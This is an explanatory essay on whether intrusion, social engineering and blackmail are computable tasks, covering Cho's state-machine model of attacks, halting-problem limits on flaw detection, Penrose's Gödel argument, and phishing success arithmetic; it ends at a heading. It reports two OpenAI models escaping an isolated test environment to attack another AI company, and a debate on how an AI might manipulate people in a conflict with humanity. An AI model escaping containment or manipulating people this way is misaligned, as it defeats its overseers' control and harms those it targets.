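# Can hacking and blackmail be reduced to computable tasks, or do they depend on human skill that no algorithm captures?

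## What the dispute is about

Criminals, spies and paid security testers break into computers partly by finding faults in software and partly by deceiving the people who use it. Some criminals then blackmail their victims with what they find. People disagree about what kind of ability this work takes. Some hold that all of it is information processing, in which the attacker takes in information, works out a next step and sends a command or message, and that a machine could learn to do the same. Others hold that it depends on human skill that no set of instructions captures, or that nobody learns just by reading. The disagreement is partly about computers and partly about a much older philosophical question, what it is to know how to do something.

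Both views appeared in an online discussion of how a conflict between humanity and an advanced AI might go. One participant expected such a system to be weaker at understanding people than at most other things. This person argued that human minds and current AI systems both come from a search that tries many variants and keeps what works. For humans the search was evolution, which judged each variant by a whole life. AI developers use gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small adjustments to a program's internal numbers to reduce its errors on examples. Basing a single adjustment on a lifetime of connected experience would take too much computation, so the examples are short and the system mostly learns patterns that show over short spans. Those patterns sometimes hold over longer spans, but less reliably where much of what matters is hidden. Much about people is hidden, and they also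 cooperate in large numbers over many years. The same participant allowed that the system might get around this problem by copying the long-range understanding people already have.

A reply took up roughly that possibility. Its writer claimed to have learned mostly from reading, and expected an AI system to do the same. The writer said the first argument might hold if developers trained their systems only on toy physical models, but they use textbooks, scientific papers, encyclopaedia articles and strangers' personal stories. A program that accurately modelled the world in those texts would, in the writer's view, know a lot about manipulating people and about long spans of time. The brief answer was that nobody gets to know doors, lamps and fridges by reading about them, and that even a keen reader learns more by trying out what a book describes, because words leave out some details.

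The participants' only evidence was their own sense of how they had learned things, and they were not quite answering one another. The first argument was about the length of the examples, the second about the breadth of human writing, and the last about what writing leaves out. None of them said it was impossible for a program to manipulate people.

### Intrusion, social engineering, blackmail

By hacking, most people mean intrusion, which is gaining access to a computer system without permission. It usually takes several steps. In *The Coming AI Hackers*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2021) describes how Chinese military hackers broke into the credit-reporting company Equifax in 2017. They got in through a flaw in the software behind a complaints website, found usernames and passwords that let them into other parts of the network, and over four months took personal information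 about 147 million people.

Social engineering is getting people to give access or information by deceiving or pressuring them. A familiar example is the phishing email, which poses as a message from a bank or a colleague. Many intrusions begin this way. Blackmail is demanding something under threat of revealing damaging information. A single crime can combine hacking, social engineering and blackmail. For example, an employee falls for a false message and gives away a password, the intruder copies private files, and the files' owner receives a blackmail demand. Hacking depends on a machine running the intruder's commands, while social engineering depends on a person believing something and blackmail on a person giving in.

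Schneier uses the word "hack" for much more than intrusion. He defines a hack as a clever exploitation of a system that subverts its rules or norms at the expense of some other part of the system. He also defines it as something the system allows but that is "unintended and unanticipated by its designers". These definitions cover any system of rules. Companies that shift profits through Irish and Dutch subsidiaries to avoid American tax are hacking the tax codes of three countries, and the hockey player who first curved the blade of his stick, when no rule mentioned it, was hacking the rules of hockey. Not every mistake in a set of rules is a vulnerability. A typing error in the American tax law of 2017 left bereaved military families with bills of $10,000 or more, but Schneier calls it only a bug because nobody could use it to pay less. He also treats people as systems, and social engineering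 as a hack of trust and authority more than of any computer.

The wide and narrow senses of hacking overlap, but neither contains the other. Tax avoidance can count as hacking in the wide sense, but it involves no intrusion. Someone who logs in with a stolen password intrudes, but shows hardly any cleverness and does nothing the designers failed to foresee. A program's success at finding loopholes in a tax code would therefore be little evidence about whether programs can fool a suspicious clerk. The wide sense also depends on what the designers intended, which the rules alone may not reveal, and Schneier grants that his definition is subjective. Whether someone has entered a computer without permission is usually a clearer question of fact, so the narrow sense is better for asking what machines can do.

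### Algorithm, computable, feasible, policy

An algorithm is a finite set of exact steps that a person or machine can carry out mechanically. Schneier uses the example of calculating the income tax owed from the year's figures. Two clerks who apply the same rules to the same figures should get the same answer.

A result is computable if some algorithm would produce it, given unlimited time and memory. It is feasible if the algorithm needs only as much time and memory as someone could actually have. Finding the combination of a bicycle lock with four ten-digit dials is computable, because trying every setting from 0000 to 9999 is certain to open it. It is also feasible, since at two seconds a try the 10,000 settings take less than six hours. The same method would eventually find a password of twenty random characters from an ordinary keyboard, so that is computable too. But with 95 possible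 characters there are about 4 × 10^39 such passwords, and trying them all at a trillion guesses a second would take roughly 10^20 years, so the search is not feasible.

A policy is a rule that gives the next action for every history of what the actor has seen and done. Anyone who plays twenty questions follows one, because a sensible next question depends on all the earlier answers. Written as a table, a complete policy for the game would need 1,048,575 entries, one for each sequence of yes-or-no answers that could come before a question. A short instruction to ask whatever comes closest to halving the remaining possibilities can largely replace the table. The table is itself an algorithm because it is finite. If an interaction has no limit on its length, there may not be an algorithm that computes the policy.

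Saying that an intruder or a con artist has a policy describes how the person behaves. It doesn't specify what goes on in the person's head or whether they could state the policy if asked.

### Four claims in one sentence

Someone who says that hacking is algorithmic may mean any of the following.

1. Some algorithm would perform the task.
2. A feasible algorithm would perform it.
3. A person could write the rules down.
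4. A machine could learn the skill from information alone, that is, from records such as text and transcripts, without acting and seeing the result.

A fair standard for "perform" is what skilled people achieve against similar targets, since no human intruder or blackmailer succeeds every time. The claim about information alone concerns how the machine learns. During an attack, it will still act and see the results, as any attacker does.

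Chess shows that a task can have rules anyone could write down and still have no feasible solution. The game is finite, so a short program could in principle follow every line of play to its end and choose the best move. But there are more than 10^40 possible positions, so the program would take far too long to finish. Beating the world champion is much easier than playing perfectly. IBM's Deep Blue did it in 1997 with a very fast search and rules for judging positions, which its engineers had largely worked out by hand with advice from grandmasters.

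Face recognition is the opposite case. Most people can pick out a friend in a crowd but cannot say how they do it, and engineers who tried to write out the rules, using measurements such as the distance between the eyes, got modest results. Training worked far better. Developers gave a program many photographs labelled with who was in them, and adjusted its internal numbers until it could tell one person from another. The finished program is a long series of multiplications and additions that a phone can do in a moment. So a feasible algorithm for recognising faces exists, although nobody could write its rules by hand. One could print out the program's millions of numbers, but that is not what people have in mind when they ask whether an expert can explain a skill.

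The face program also learned from records alone, and was never corrected by approaching the wrong person. Chess is a reason not to generalise from this. DeepMind's AlphaZero reached superhuman strength in 2017 from the rules and millions of games against itself, without studying any human games. Its success is evidence that a machine can learn chess by practice, but doesn't show whether a library of old games would have been enough.

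Some of the claims imply others. A machine that has learned a skill from records is a program running on real hardware, so if such learning is possible, then a feasible algorithm exists, and therefore an algorithm exists. Rules that a person can write down guarantee an algorithm but not a feasible one, as perfect chess shows. If no algorithm could do the job, the other three claims are false too. But showing that hackers cannot explain their skill, or that nobody could learn it from books, does not rule out a machine that learns by practice.

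### Who holds what

In *What is the AGI in Offensive Security?* (2026), Youngwoong Cho argues that some algorithm could carry out any attack on a digital system. Cho rejects the common picture of hacking as "a dark art" and treats the attacker as a policy that reads the exchange so far and computes the next input. Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith deny that an algorithm could succeed when the attack depends on how a person responds, because they think no mathematical model can capture how people converse and behave.

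A stronger claim is that a feasible algorithm exists. The security engineer Eric Rescorla (2026) implies this in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* when he writes that existing models "can mount sophisticated cyber attacks". If he is right, that settles the question for at least some intrusions, since a model running on a computer is a feasible algorithm. In 2021, Schneier predicted that AI systems would themselves become hackers, in his broad sense of the word, and thought some of this would need no major research breakthrough. By 2026 there was an example. In *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle*, Schneier describes how two OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment and attacked another AI company.

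The same incident prompted a speaker on the podcast Risky Bulletin to argue that "cyber is people". The slogan sums up the human side of the dispute well, but it has two possible meanings. It might mean that no machine could do what skilled attackers do, and a successful attack by a machine would be evidence against that. Or it might mean that people choose the targets, give the orders and live with the consequences, which could remain true however well machines perform.

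Those who expect machines to manage the whole job often appeal to history. Schneier says people used to assume that reading a chest X-ray took a trained radiologist, and now see it as a rote task that a computer can also do. A participant in *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, a published conversation about the prospects for advanced AI, makes a similar point. Fifteen years earlier, sceptics had named basic image recognition and the board game Go as things machines could not do, and "basically all that has fallen". These examples are a fair reply to anyone who treats a present failure as a permanent limit. They are weaker as a prediction, because Go has an unambiguous score and image recognition had an enormous supply of labelled examples, and it is hard to see where either would come from for blackmail. "Rote" is also an odd word for reading X-rays, because it suggests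 a routine that a radiologist could have dictated. The programs that do it learned from labelled images, much as the face program did.

Cho says a person could, at least in theory, write down the rules for hacking and blackmail, even when a human attacker is running the procedure in his head. The obvious authorities for the opposite view are the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, who held that people know more than they can tell, and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who denied that experts work by following rules at all.

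The participants in the online exchange disagreed about how much can be learned from information alone, with one trusting the breadth of human writing and another trusting practice. A person can doubt what machines have learned so far and still think algorithms are capable of the task, as the alignment researcher Nathan Helm-Burger shows in *All of Nathan Helm-Burger's Comments + Replies*. Writing about AI in general, he says that the missing piece is "mastery", meaning the skilful ability to model, predict and deliberately manipulate some part of reality, and he does not think this is "an algorithmic limitation, exactly".

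*The Agent Web Model* (2020) presents a position that doesn't depend on any view about books. It treats website hacking as a problem for reinforcement learning, which is training by trial, in which actions that score well become more likely. In the model, the website's internal logic determines how the site reacts to each action. The program being trained may not have access to the site's true state, so it has to keep its own imperfect record of it. Hidden variables were given in the online exchange as a reason to expect machines to do badly with people, but here they are an ordinary part of the problem, and the program can probe the site for more information.

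## Breaking into a computer as a computation

Cho gives the most direct argument that some algorithm could carry out any break-in. The argument covers only an attacker and a digital machine, and leaves out the employee who might give away a password over the telephone. Cho wants to show that this kind of hacking is the manipulation of strings (finite sequences of symbols).

### Cho's reduction

Cho first models the target as a state machine, M = (S, Σ, O, g). S is the set of states, each a complete description of the machine at one moment, including everything in its memory and on its disk. Σ is the finite alphabet from which the attacker builds inputs, such as the 256 possible values of a byte, and O is the alphabet of outputs. The function g takes the current state and an input string and gives a new state and an output string. At a login prompt, for example, the system waits for a username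 and then a password. The right password moves it to a logged-in state and produces a welcome message, while a wrong one produces a warning and leaves it waiting.

Cho represents the attacker as a policy, π, that maps the history of outputs received so far to the next input string. Someone who works through a list of common passwords until the system lets them in or locks them out follows a very simple policy. A better attacker would also notice the wording of an error message or how long the system took to answer, and a policy can depend on these details because they are also part of the history.

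A whole exchange can be written as a single string, with markers between messages so that anyone could recover the original. A computable policy can be written as a program, which is also a string. A language model predicts the next piece of text from the text before it, and a policy gives the next input from the history before it. Cho therefore argues that for any computable policy, some setting of a model's internal numbers makes the model respond almost exactly as the policy would, "in the limit of sufficient data, capacity, and training".

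The account of the target holds up well, since digital computers take in and give out discrete symbols, and Cho allows for chance by letting g return a set of possible next states. Cho excludes analogue physical processes, such as the heat coming off a chip, but an attacker who measured the heat would still record it as a finite number of digits.

The encoding of exchanges is also correct, but it proves very little about whether an algorithm produced them. Writing down the results of a thousand coin tosses as a string of heads and tails doesn't show that an algorithm chose them. Likewise, the transcript of an attack records what the attacker sent, but not how the attacker came up with it.

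The weak point is Cho's definition of a hacker as "an algorithmic procedure" that produces the next input from the history. People who think hacking depends on skill that no algorithm captures would reject that definition, and Cho gives them no independent reason to accept it. The proof that a policy has a finite description applies only to computable policies. Cho is more careful in one place, saying that an attacker's reasoning can be represented as an algorithm "to the extent that it yields an effective method for choosing inputs". But an effective method is an algorithm, so both sides could agree to that sentence.

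Cho's definition leaves out policies that no program computes. Such policies exist if exchanges can go on without limit, because there are then more policies than programs. Programs are finite strings, so one could list them all in order of length, and with them every policy that a program computes. One could then describe a new policy that differs from the first policy on the list in its response to the first possible history, from the second policy in its response to the second history, and so on. This policy isn't on the list, so no program computes it. That doesn't mean any human hacker follows such a policy, but Cho's definition rules out the possibility in advance.

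The step about language models has a different problem, which is that training may not find a suitable setting of the internal numbers even if one exists. Training adjusts a model to fit examples, and any finite collection of transcripts fits many different policies, which may give different inputs for a history outside the collection. Cho writes that a model trained on a large enough body of recorded exchanges learns which input is likely to come next. That is close to the claim that a machine can learn to hack from information alone, and Cho offers no experiment to support it. The phrase "in the limit" also lets the model and its training data grow as large as necessary, so no conclusion follows about existing models. Cho accepts this and says the argument does not imply that current models can attack systems on their own.

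Cho also excludes human cognition from the model. This is reasonable for the target, since the model covers machines and not their users, but harder to justify for the attacker, who is often human and whose thinking Cho has already described as information processing.

### A policy as a finite table

A stronger argument needs no assumption about how attackers think. A complete policy for twenty questions fits in a finite table, and so does a policy for any exchange of limited length. Suppose an attack involves at most n messages in each direction, each at most m symbols long, written in an alphabet of k symbols. There are then N = 1 + k + k² + ... + k^m possible messages. After t replies there are at most N^t histories, so the table needs no more than 1 + N + N² + ... + N^(n−1) rows. Each row gives the message to send after one history. A program that stores the table and looks up the current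 history computes the policy.

The number of possible entries is finite whether the attacker chooses them by logic, long experience, or a faculty unknown to science. Real attacks are limited in length because people die and cables carry only so many symbols a second. A limit of a hundred years would cover any attack by one person. If timing matters, one can divide the hundred years into very short intervals and count sending nothing as one of the possible inputs.

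A fixed table can do as well as a hacker who is inconsistent, doing one thing on Monday and another on Tuesday. Such a hacker is choosing among several tables, by mood or by chance. The hacker's success rate against a given set of targets is then an average of the rates those tables would achieve, and at least one of those rates must be as high as the average.

This shows that some algorithm can match any human attacker in an exchange of limited length with a digital system. But the result is very weak, because nobody could store the table. If the target sends ten replies of exactly 100 characters each, from an alphabet of 95, there are 95^1000 possible sets of replies, or about 10^1978, while the observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms.

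The attack table is computable even if nobody knows what is in it, though this doesn't help anyone find out. The same is true of the answer to Goldbach's conjecture, which claims that every even number greater than two is the sum of two prime numbers. One short program prints "true" and another prints "false". One of them is correct, so the answer is computable even if nobody knows which program that is.

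Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), used a table of this kind to argue that behaving intelligently is not enough to be intelligent. He imagined a machine for typed conversations of limited length, whose programmers have written out every such conversation in which the machine's side makes sense. When a person types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that starts the same way and sends the next line. It would answer as well as an intelligent person, but only by looking up replies. Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the information processing that produces it. Hanoch Ben-Yami, in *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005), agreed that the machine is not intelligent but thought Block had the wrong reason. In his view, the fault is in how the machine uses language, because it gives only the answers its programmers gave it. He compared it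 to a man wooing someone with romantic poetry that a friend whispers in his ear.

Both philosophers would presumably agree that the programmers needed intelligence to write the table. Whoever filled in an attack table would likewise have to know already what works against the target. So the table's existence doesn't show that anyone could build such an attacker, or that hacking takes no intelligence. But if a lookup table did get into a company's network, the company would lose its files just as it would to a human attacker. When we ask what machines can do, whether anyone could build the attacker therefore matters more than whether it is intelligent.

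### Three tries at a lock

A small example shows the difference between lacking skill and lacking information. A lock's owner chooses its four-digit code at random from the 10,000 possibilities. The lock shuts permanently after three wrong tries. A guesser learns from each wrong try only that the code is something else.

The first guess succeeds with probability 1/10,000. The guesser reaches the second try with probability 9,999/10,000 and then has a 1 in 9,999 chance of being right, so the second try also has a 1/10,000 chance of opening the lock. The same is true of the third. Blind guessing therefore opens the lock 3 times in 10,000, whether the guesser is an experienced burglar, a child or a short program. A mental faculty that no algorithm could copy would not improve the odds, because the guesser's only evidence about the code is that earlier guesses were wrong.

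The lock also shows why it is uninformative to say that some algorithm would succeed. Every lock has an algorithm that opens it immediately, namely a program that enters its code first. But no fixed list of three guesses opens more than 3 of the 10,000 possible locks. A useful claim about hacking has to be about one policy applied to many targets, with no advance information about which target it will get.

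A little more information can greatly improve an intruder's odds. If the owner had picked a birth year between 1940 and 2009, with each year equally likely, three guesses would succeed 3 times in 70, or a little over 4% of the time. If the lock had no limit on tries and each dial clicked at the right digit, an intruder would need at most 40 settings instead of 10,000. A program can use this information as easily as a person can. Real intruders also spend much of their effort getting information, such as the passwords the Equifax intruders found.

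### Why no program can judge every program

Breaking into software often means finding a flaw in a program, and mathematicians have proved that no algorithm can do this perfectly. The proof starts from the halting problem, which the philosopher and computer scientist William Rapaport describes in *Will AI Succeed?* (2022). The problem is to write a single program H that correctly determines, for any program and any input, whether the program would eventually stop on that input or run forever. In 1936 Alan Turing proved a version of the result that H cannot exist.

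If someone had written H, they could also write a program, D, that takes the text of any program and uses H to find out whether that program would stop when given its own text as input. If H outputs "stops", D runs forever, and if H outputs "runs forever", D stops. When D is given its own text, it therefore does the opposite of whatever H outputs about it. H is wrong either way, so no such program as H is possible.

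Some individual cases are still easy. A program that only prints a greeting obviously stops. The engineer Robert J. Marks (2022) points out in *Non-Computable You* that people can often settle a case by running the program and seeing it stop. But they can't settle it this way while the program is still running, because a program that has run for a year might stop five seconds later.

In the early 1950s Henry Rice extended the result to almost every other question about what programs do. He proved what is now called Rice's theorem, that no program can tell correctly in every case whether a given program has a particular property of behaviour, if some programs have that property and others lack it. Marks gives the example of whether a program will ever print the number three. He imagines a program that checks even numbers one after another for an exception to Goldbach's conjecture, and that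 prints a three and stops if it finds one. Knowing whether it will ever print a three requires knowing whether it will ever stop.

The same method works for security flaws. Given any program P, we can build a larger program that runs P in a sealed-off area, where P cannot affect anything else. If P ever finishes, the larger program then sends the owner's private files to anyone who asks. The larger program therefore has a security flaw exactly when P finishes. A flaw detector that was right about every program would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. Any detector people build must therefore sometimes give a wrong answer or no answer.

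However, an intruder doesn't need a detector that is always right. Suppose the flaw is that some finite input puts the program into a forbidden state after a finite number of steps. A searcher with a copy of the program can run the first possible input for one step, then the first two inputs for two steps each, then the first three for three steps each, and so on. Every input eventually gets as many steps as it needs, so the search will find any flaw of this kind. If there is no such flaw, the search never ends, and the searcher never learns that the program is safe. This is worse for defenders, who would like proof that there are no flaws, than for attackers, who need to find only one.

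Some flaws make the program hang forever on a certain input, which the search can't confirm by waiting. The search also depends on having a private copy of the program to experiment on, because a live system may shut the searcher out after a few failures.

The theorem also does not directly apply to real machines, because the halting problem is about programs with unlimited memory. A computer with a fixed amount of memory has finitely many states, so an algorithm can decide whether any input leads to the forbidden state. The algorithm begins with the starting state and lists every state that a single input symbol could lead to, then every state that could follow from those, and continues until no new states appear. It must eventually stop because the number of states is finite. If the forbidden state is not on the list, no input can produce it.

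But the list would be extremely long. One kilobyte of memory is 8,192 bits, and each bit can be 0 or 1, so there are 2^8192 possible states, or about 10^2466. A modern phone has millions of times as much memory. A complete check of a real computer is therefore possible in principle but not in practice.

As in chess, though, success doesn't require perfection. Programmers write code with a lot of regular structure, and most of the 2^8192 states would never come up. A searcher also doesn't have to try inputs one at a time. Cho describes automatic exploit generators, which treat the unknown parts of an input as variables and solve for values that would cause a fault.

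### Gödel, Penrose and human insight

Human hackers don't find every flaw either. The Shellshock flaw in Bash, a widely used program, was not publicly known from 1989 until 2014, although anyone could read the source code. If it is fair to judge a machine against skilled people, undecidability is no reason to expect the machine to fail, unless people can do something that algorithms cannot. The philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose have argued that people can, at least in mathematics.

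Lucas's 1961 argument relies on a theorem by the logician Kurt Gödel. A formal system is a set of axioms and exact rules for deriving statements from them, and it is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its opposite. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic contains a statement it can neither prove nor disprove. Rapaport illustrates the idea informally with a sentence named G, which reads "G is unprovable". If G were false, it would be provable, and the system would have proved something false. So G must be true, and therefore unprovable. Lucas argued that every machine embodies a formal system, so for every consistent machine that can do arithmetic, there is a statement that it cannot prove but that "we can see to be true". He concluded that minds are not machines.

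Penrose made a similar argument in terms of programs that stop or run forever. Suppose that mathematicians trust a program A to identify computations that never end. A takes two numbers, q and n, and stops only if program number q runs forever on input n. Using the same number for both inputs turns A into a program with a single input, so it appears in the numbered list of all such programs, say as number k. Running program k on input k is then the same computation as running A on k and k. If that computation stopped, this would show that it runs forever, which is a contradiction. So it runs forever, and A never stops to show this. Anyone who trusts A and follows this reasoning therefore knows something that A cannot establish. Penrose concluded that mathematicians do not discover truths by following an algorithm that they could know to be reliable.

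The argument's weak point is that it assumes A is reliable. The reasoning proves only that the computation runs forever if A is reliable. To conclude that it does run forever, a mathematician has to know that A is reliable, and nobody knows this about whatever process goes on in a mathematician's head. Rapaport makes the same objection to Lucas. Gödel's theorem implies only that G is true if the system is consistent, and Gödel also proved that such a system cannot prove its own consistency. Rapaport adds that a second computer could prove that the first computer's G is unprovable, and so could recognise that it is true.

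The computer scientist Jon Doyle gave a related reply to Penrose in 1990. Mathematicians can extend a system by adding a reflection principle, which is roughly the assumption that whatever the system proves is true. Doyle argued that if ideal mathematicians can discover truths this way, we must suppose that computers can too. In 1951, Turing had noted that mathematicians make mistakes, which he thought was unavoidable if they were sometimes to find an entirely new method. Their mistakes matter because Lucas compares people with a machine that never contradicts itself, and people do contradict themselves. According to Rapaport, most logicians think that Lucas and Penrose are wrong. The logician Wesley Wrigley argues against Penrose's conclusion in *Gödel and the nature of the mind*.

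Even if Lucas and Penrose were right, their argument would not easily extend to hacking. They describe a statement or computation constructed to defeat one particular algorithm, whereas a typical software flaw is something like a missing check on the length of an input. Being able to see that Gödel's sentence is true doesn't make such a flaw easier to exploit, and the search described above would eventually find it.

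Marks claims more broadly that human creativity as a whole is non-computable. In a conversation published by Mind Matters (2021), he cites Penrose in support, and says that Penrose looked to quantum physics as possibly the only non-algorithmic process in nature. In his book, Marks describes creativity as "by definition non-algorithmic". Cho makes the opposite mistake by defining the attacker as an algorithm. Neither definition is evidence about what happens when a person finds a way into a computer.

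Marks also offers examples of sudden inspiration. The mathematician Carl Friedrich Gauss, for instance, solved a problem "like a sudden flash of lightning" and could not say how he had done it. Hackers may well have similar experiences. But these stories show only that people are not aware of the steps that lead to their ideas. People are also unaware of the steps they use to recognise faces, yet programs can now recognise faces.

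Marks agrees with the software developer Alex Altair that the scientific method isn't an algorithm, even though it comes as a list of steps, because one step is to form a hypothesis and the list doesn't specify how. A list of steps for hacking might similarly include guessing where the programmers were careless. Such a list isn't an algorithm, but an exact procedure for producing good guesses might still exist. An instruction to choose a strong move in chess is just as incomplete, yet computer programs choose strong moves by following exact procedures.

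One of Marks's own projects makes it harder to apply his argument to hacking. He and a colleague used a program to search for rules that would help a simulated group of prey survive predators for as long as possible. The program found a strategy in which one animal led all the predators around in circles while the rest huddled in a corner. Marks writes that this was a complete surprise and that nobody had explicitly written it into the code. He still denies that the program was creative, because it compared strategies exactly as he and his colleague had told it to. That may be a sensible use of the word, but by the same standard a program could find a way into a bank that no security expert had thought of without being creative, so an intruder doesn't need creativity in Marks's sense.

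Everything a hacker does at the keyboard in a lifetime would fit in a finite table, and an algorithm could reproduce it by reading from that table. Observing hackers at work therefore could not show that their skill is non-computable. That claim could be true only of what they would do in exchanges of unlimited length, which never take place.

Rapaport makes a similar demand, arguing that because computability is a mathematical notion, only a mathematical or logical proof can establish that something is not computable, as Turing's did for the halting problem. Failing to find a program is not enough. No such proof about human thinking has won general acceptance, so Rapaport sees no current reason to believe that thinking is beyond computation. He also points out that AI researchers need to show only that an algorithm can reach the same results as human thinking. They don't have to show that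 the brain is a computer or copy the way people think.

The lack of a proof of non-computability doesn't show that an algorithm exists, and Rapaport doesn't claim that it does. He also raises a difficulty for his own argument. Thinking is an informal notion, so perhaps no one can prove anything mathematical about it, in which case it would be unfair to criticise the other side for having no proof. This difficulty is much smaller for breaking into a particular digital machine, because Cho's model defines the task exactly, as finding inputs that take the system from its starting state to the one the attacker wants. It is therefore fair to ask for a proof, and for attacks of limited length the table shows that no proof of non-computability is possible.

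The remaining question is whether a program small and fast enough to run could match a skilled intruder. In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2024), Rapaport objects that Landgrebe and Smith have shown only that human-level AI is practically impossible with current mathematical techniques, not that it is logically impossible. The distinction matters in philosophy, but practical impossibility would be enough to prevent a machine from breaking into a bank's computers. The finite table and the lack of an accepted proof give no reason to think such a program is possible, and the theorems about halting and program behaviour do not rule it out.

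## Whether a human target makes the task non-computable

Cho's argument about state machines may not apply if an attacker gets into a bank by deceiving a clerk over the phone. Nobody can list the clerk's possible states or write down the function that turns a caller's words into the clerk's next action. Landgrebe and Smith make the most developed case that people differ from machines in this way, in *There is no Artificial General Intelligence* (2019) and their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022). They write about intelligence and conversation in general, but their conclusion would also cover con artists.

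### The argument from complex systems

An anonymous reviewer condensed the book's argument to four steps in Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* (2023), published on a blog whose readers often discuss the risks of AI:

1. Anyone who wants to build a machine with human-level general intelligence must emulate in software the kind of system that produces such intelligence.
2. Human intelligence comes from a complex, dynamic system.
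3. Nobody can model a complex system mathematically in a way that lets a computer emulate it.
4. So no computer can have general intelligence.

According to the book, more data or better hardware would not help, because the obstacle exists for "a priori reasons of mathematics".

A complex system, in their sense, is one that nobody can separate from its surroundings and fully describe with equations. The orbits of the planets are not complex in this sense, since very little outside the solar system affects them. Weather, turbulence and the economy are complex, and the authors say the human mind and body are too. In support, the reviewer adds that a single neuron contains 100,000 different types of RNA molecule, and that in 2023 scientists still could not model the behaviour of a roundworm with only 302 neurons, although they had mapped all the connections between them.

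Landgrebe and Smith apply the argument to conversation. They claim that no mathematical model fits human dialogue, so no program can implement one, and that a machine that can't hold a conversation lacks general intelligence. They give three reasons. Dialogue does not meet the conditions for any known type of model. It varies as much as human culture does, so there could never be enough examples to train a machine. People also leave much of their meaning unspoken, so a transcript doesn't contain it.

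If this is right, it seems to rule out machine con artists, whose main tool would be conversation. Deception also depends on the unspoken part of a conversation. Landgrebe and Smith describe a used-car buyer who watches the seller for signs of dishonesty because the seller knows more about the car. A dishonest seller has to notice the buyer's doubts in much the same way, which Landgrebe and Smith think takes a lifetime's experience of other people.

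### Non-Markovian and non-ergodic

The reviewer distinguishes Markovian from non-Markovian processes to explain why Landgrebe and Smith, the book's authors, think learning from samples must fail. A process is Markovian if the chances of what happens next depend only on its present state. In snakes and ladders, for example, a player's next square depends only on the present square and the roll of the die. In a non-Markovian process, the earlier history matters as well. Landgrebe and Smith give the example of a conversation between Mary and Jack. In the seventh round, Mary makes a remark that Jack can interpret only by going back to something from the third. It reminds him of an experience Mary knows nothing about, and he answers with that in mind, so his answer makes sense to him but baffles her.

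A process is ergodic if watching one case for long enough gives the same averages as watching many cases at once. Rolling dice is ergodic because one fair die rolled 6,000 times shows about as many sixes as 6,000 fair dice rolled once. Phone scams would be non-ergodic in a town where half the residents believe every caller who claims to be from their bank and the other half believe none. Callers would succeed half the time across the town, but repeated calls to any one resident would succeed either every time or never.

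A program that learns from examples finds regularities in a sample and applies them to new cases, so the new cases have to resemble the old ones. A spam filter, for instance, learns from emails that people have moved to their spam folders, and it makes mistakes when a different kind of email arrives. According to the book, new behaviour can appear at every stage of a human process, so the examples come from a "constantly changing, evasive distribution". After newspapers warn of a telephone fraud, people may answer such calls differently, which would make last year's transcripts a poor guide to their answers. In Jack's case, no transcript would include the memory behind his answer either.

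The conversation is non-Markovian because it depends on earlier remarks, but a policy can handle this by treating the entire conversation so far as the present state. It can then use the third round when choosing what to say in the eighth. Jack's private memory remains hidden from the policy, as it was from Mary.

How much non-ergodicity matters depends on what the attacker wants. The town's 50% average is enough for a fraudster who can ring everyone and doesn't mind who pays, but it is little use to one who is after a particular resident's savings. Changes in behaviour are more serious because they put every average out of date. This affects human fraudsters too, and a person or a program can respond by continuing to learn.

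Landgrebe and Smith also call each remark in a dialogue "erratic" and compare it to radioactive decay. The comparison weakens their argument, because although nothing determines beforehand when a given atom will decay, physicists can predict very accurately how many atoms in a gram of material will decay in an hour. Elsewhere in the paper, Landgrebe and Smith themselves cite radioactive decay as something that equations describe adequately.

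Weather is another complex system that people forecast usefully. In the comments on the review at Astral Codex Ten, one reader pointed out that no human reading radar data will predict rain more reliably than the American weather agency's supercomputers. Another noted that we can be confident winter will be colder than summer without knowing whether it will rain in twelve days. Both examples count against the third step if "model" means a useful forecast. They don't refute it if "emulate" means an exact copy, but then it is doubtful that a deceiver needs to emulate anyone.

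### Deceiving people without emulating one

Landgrebe and Smith set a very high standard for machine conversation. The machine must be able to hold a spoken conversation of any length, see and respond to the other person's gestures and expressions, and do more than answer questions. The other person must never need the special effort that talking to a machine usually takes.

A phishing email is a single written message, and its sender picks the subject and can give up on anyone who asks awkward questions. The recipient is rarely an expert judge. Maguire, Moser and Maguire (2020), in *Are people smarter than machines?*, discuss tests in which a program tries to pass for human. They expect that when ordinary people are the judges, the most successful programs will exploit the weaknesses of human psychology.

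Landgrebe and Smith accept that machines may learn to handle very predictable conversations, such as booking a hotel room or a haircut by telephone. A fraud that uses the same story on every target may be closer to these conversations than to open-ended ones.

A commenter at Astral Codex Ten described calls from a man with a Southern accent asking for donations for the police, or something similar. He was convincing until about the second call, when the commenter's household noticed that he used exactly the same phrases and intonation each time and realised the voice was automated. The commenter told the story to show that such imitations lack depth, and this one clearly did. But it also shows that a system with no understanding can pass for a person for the length of a call.

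People may also respond to a program that imitates humans poorly. Landgrebe and Smith discuss XiaoIce, a chatbot Microsoft released in 2014. Its developers claimed that it had communicated with more than 660 million users and formed long-term relationships with many of them. Landgrebe and Smith thought its bland, inconsistent replies would immediately reveal that it was a machine and stop "any sane user" from forming such a relationship. The developers had an obvious interest in making their claim, but if it was even partly right, a program can hold people's attention and affection while conversing much less well than a human.

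A deceiver can be almost certain of fooling somebody without being able to predict what any particular person will do. Suppose a message deceives 2% of the people who receive it, and the sender approaches 1,000 people. The expected number of successes is 1,000 × 0.02 = 20. If the recipients react independently, the actual number will be between 12 and 28 about 19 times out of 20, and the chance of no successes is 0.98^1000, which is less than 2 in a billion.

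The same message sent to one chosen person fails 98% of the time. If the attacker sends it to all 50 employees of a company and needs only one to fall for it, the chance of success is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%, although an employee who gets suspicious and warns the others would reduce it. A blackmailer benefits less from having many possible targets, because a damaging secret usually gives leverage over only one person or a few.

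The arithmetic only assumes that a machine could achieve the 2% success rate, but it shows that an attacker can do a lot of harm with a rate far too low to demonstrate an understanding of people.

Commenters at Astral Codex Ten made a related point about pinball. Programmers can write a pinball game in which the ball bounces as a real one might, even though nobody can calculate exactly where a real ball will end up after many bounces, because tiny errors in measuring its starting position keep growing. Similarly, a program that impersonates a bank may only need to write a plausible message, since the victim doesn't know exactly what the bank's staff would have written.

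### Whether human manipulators face the same obstacle

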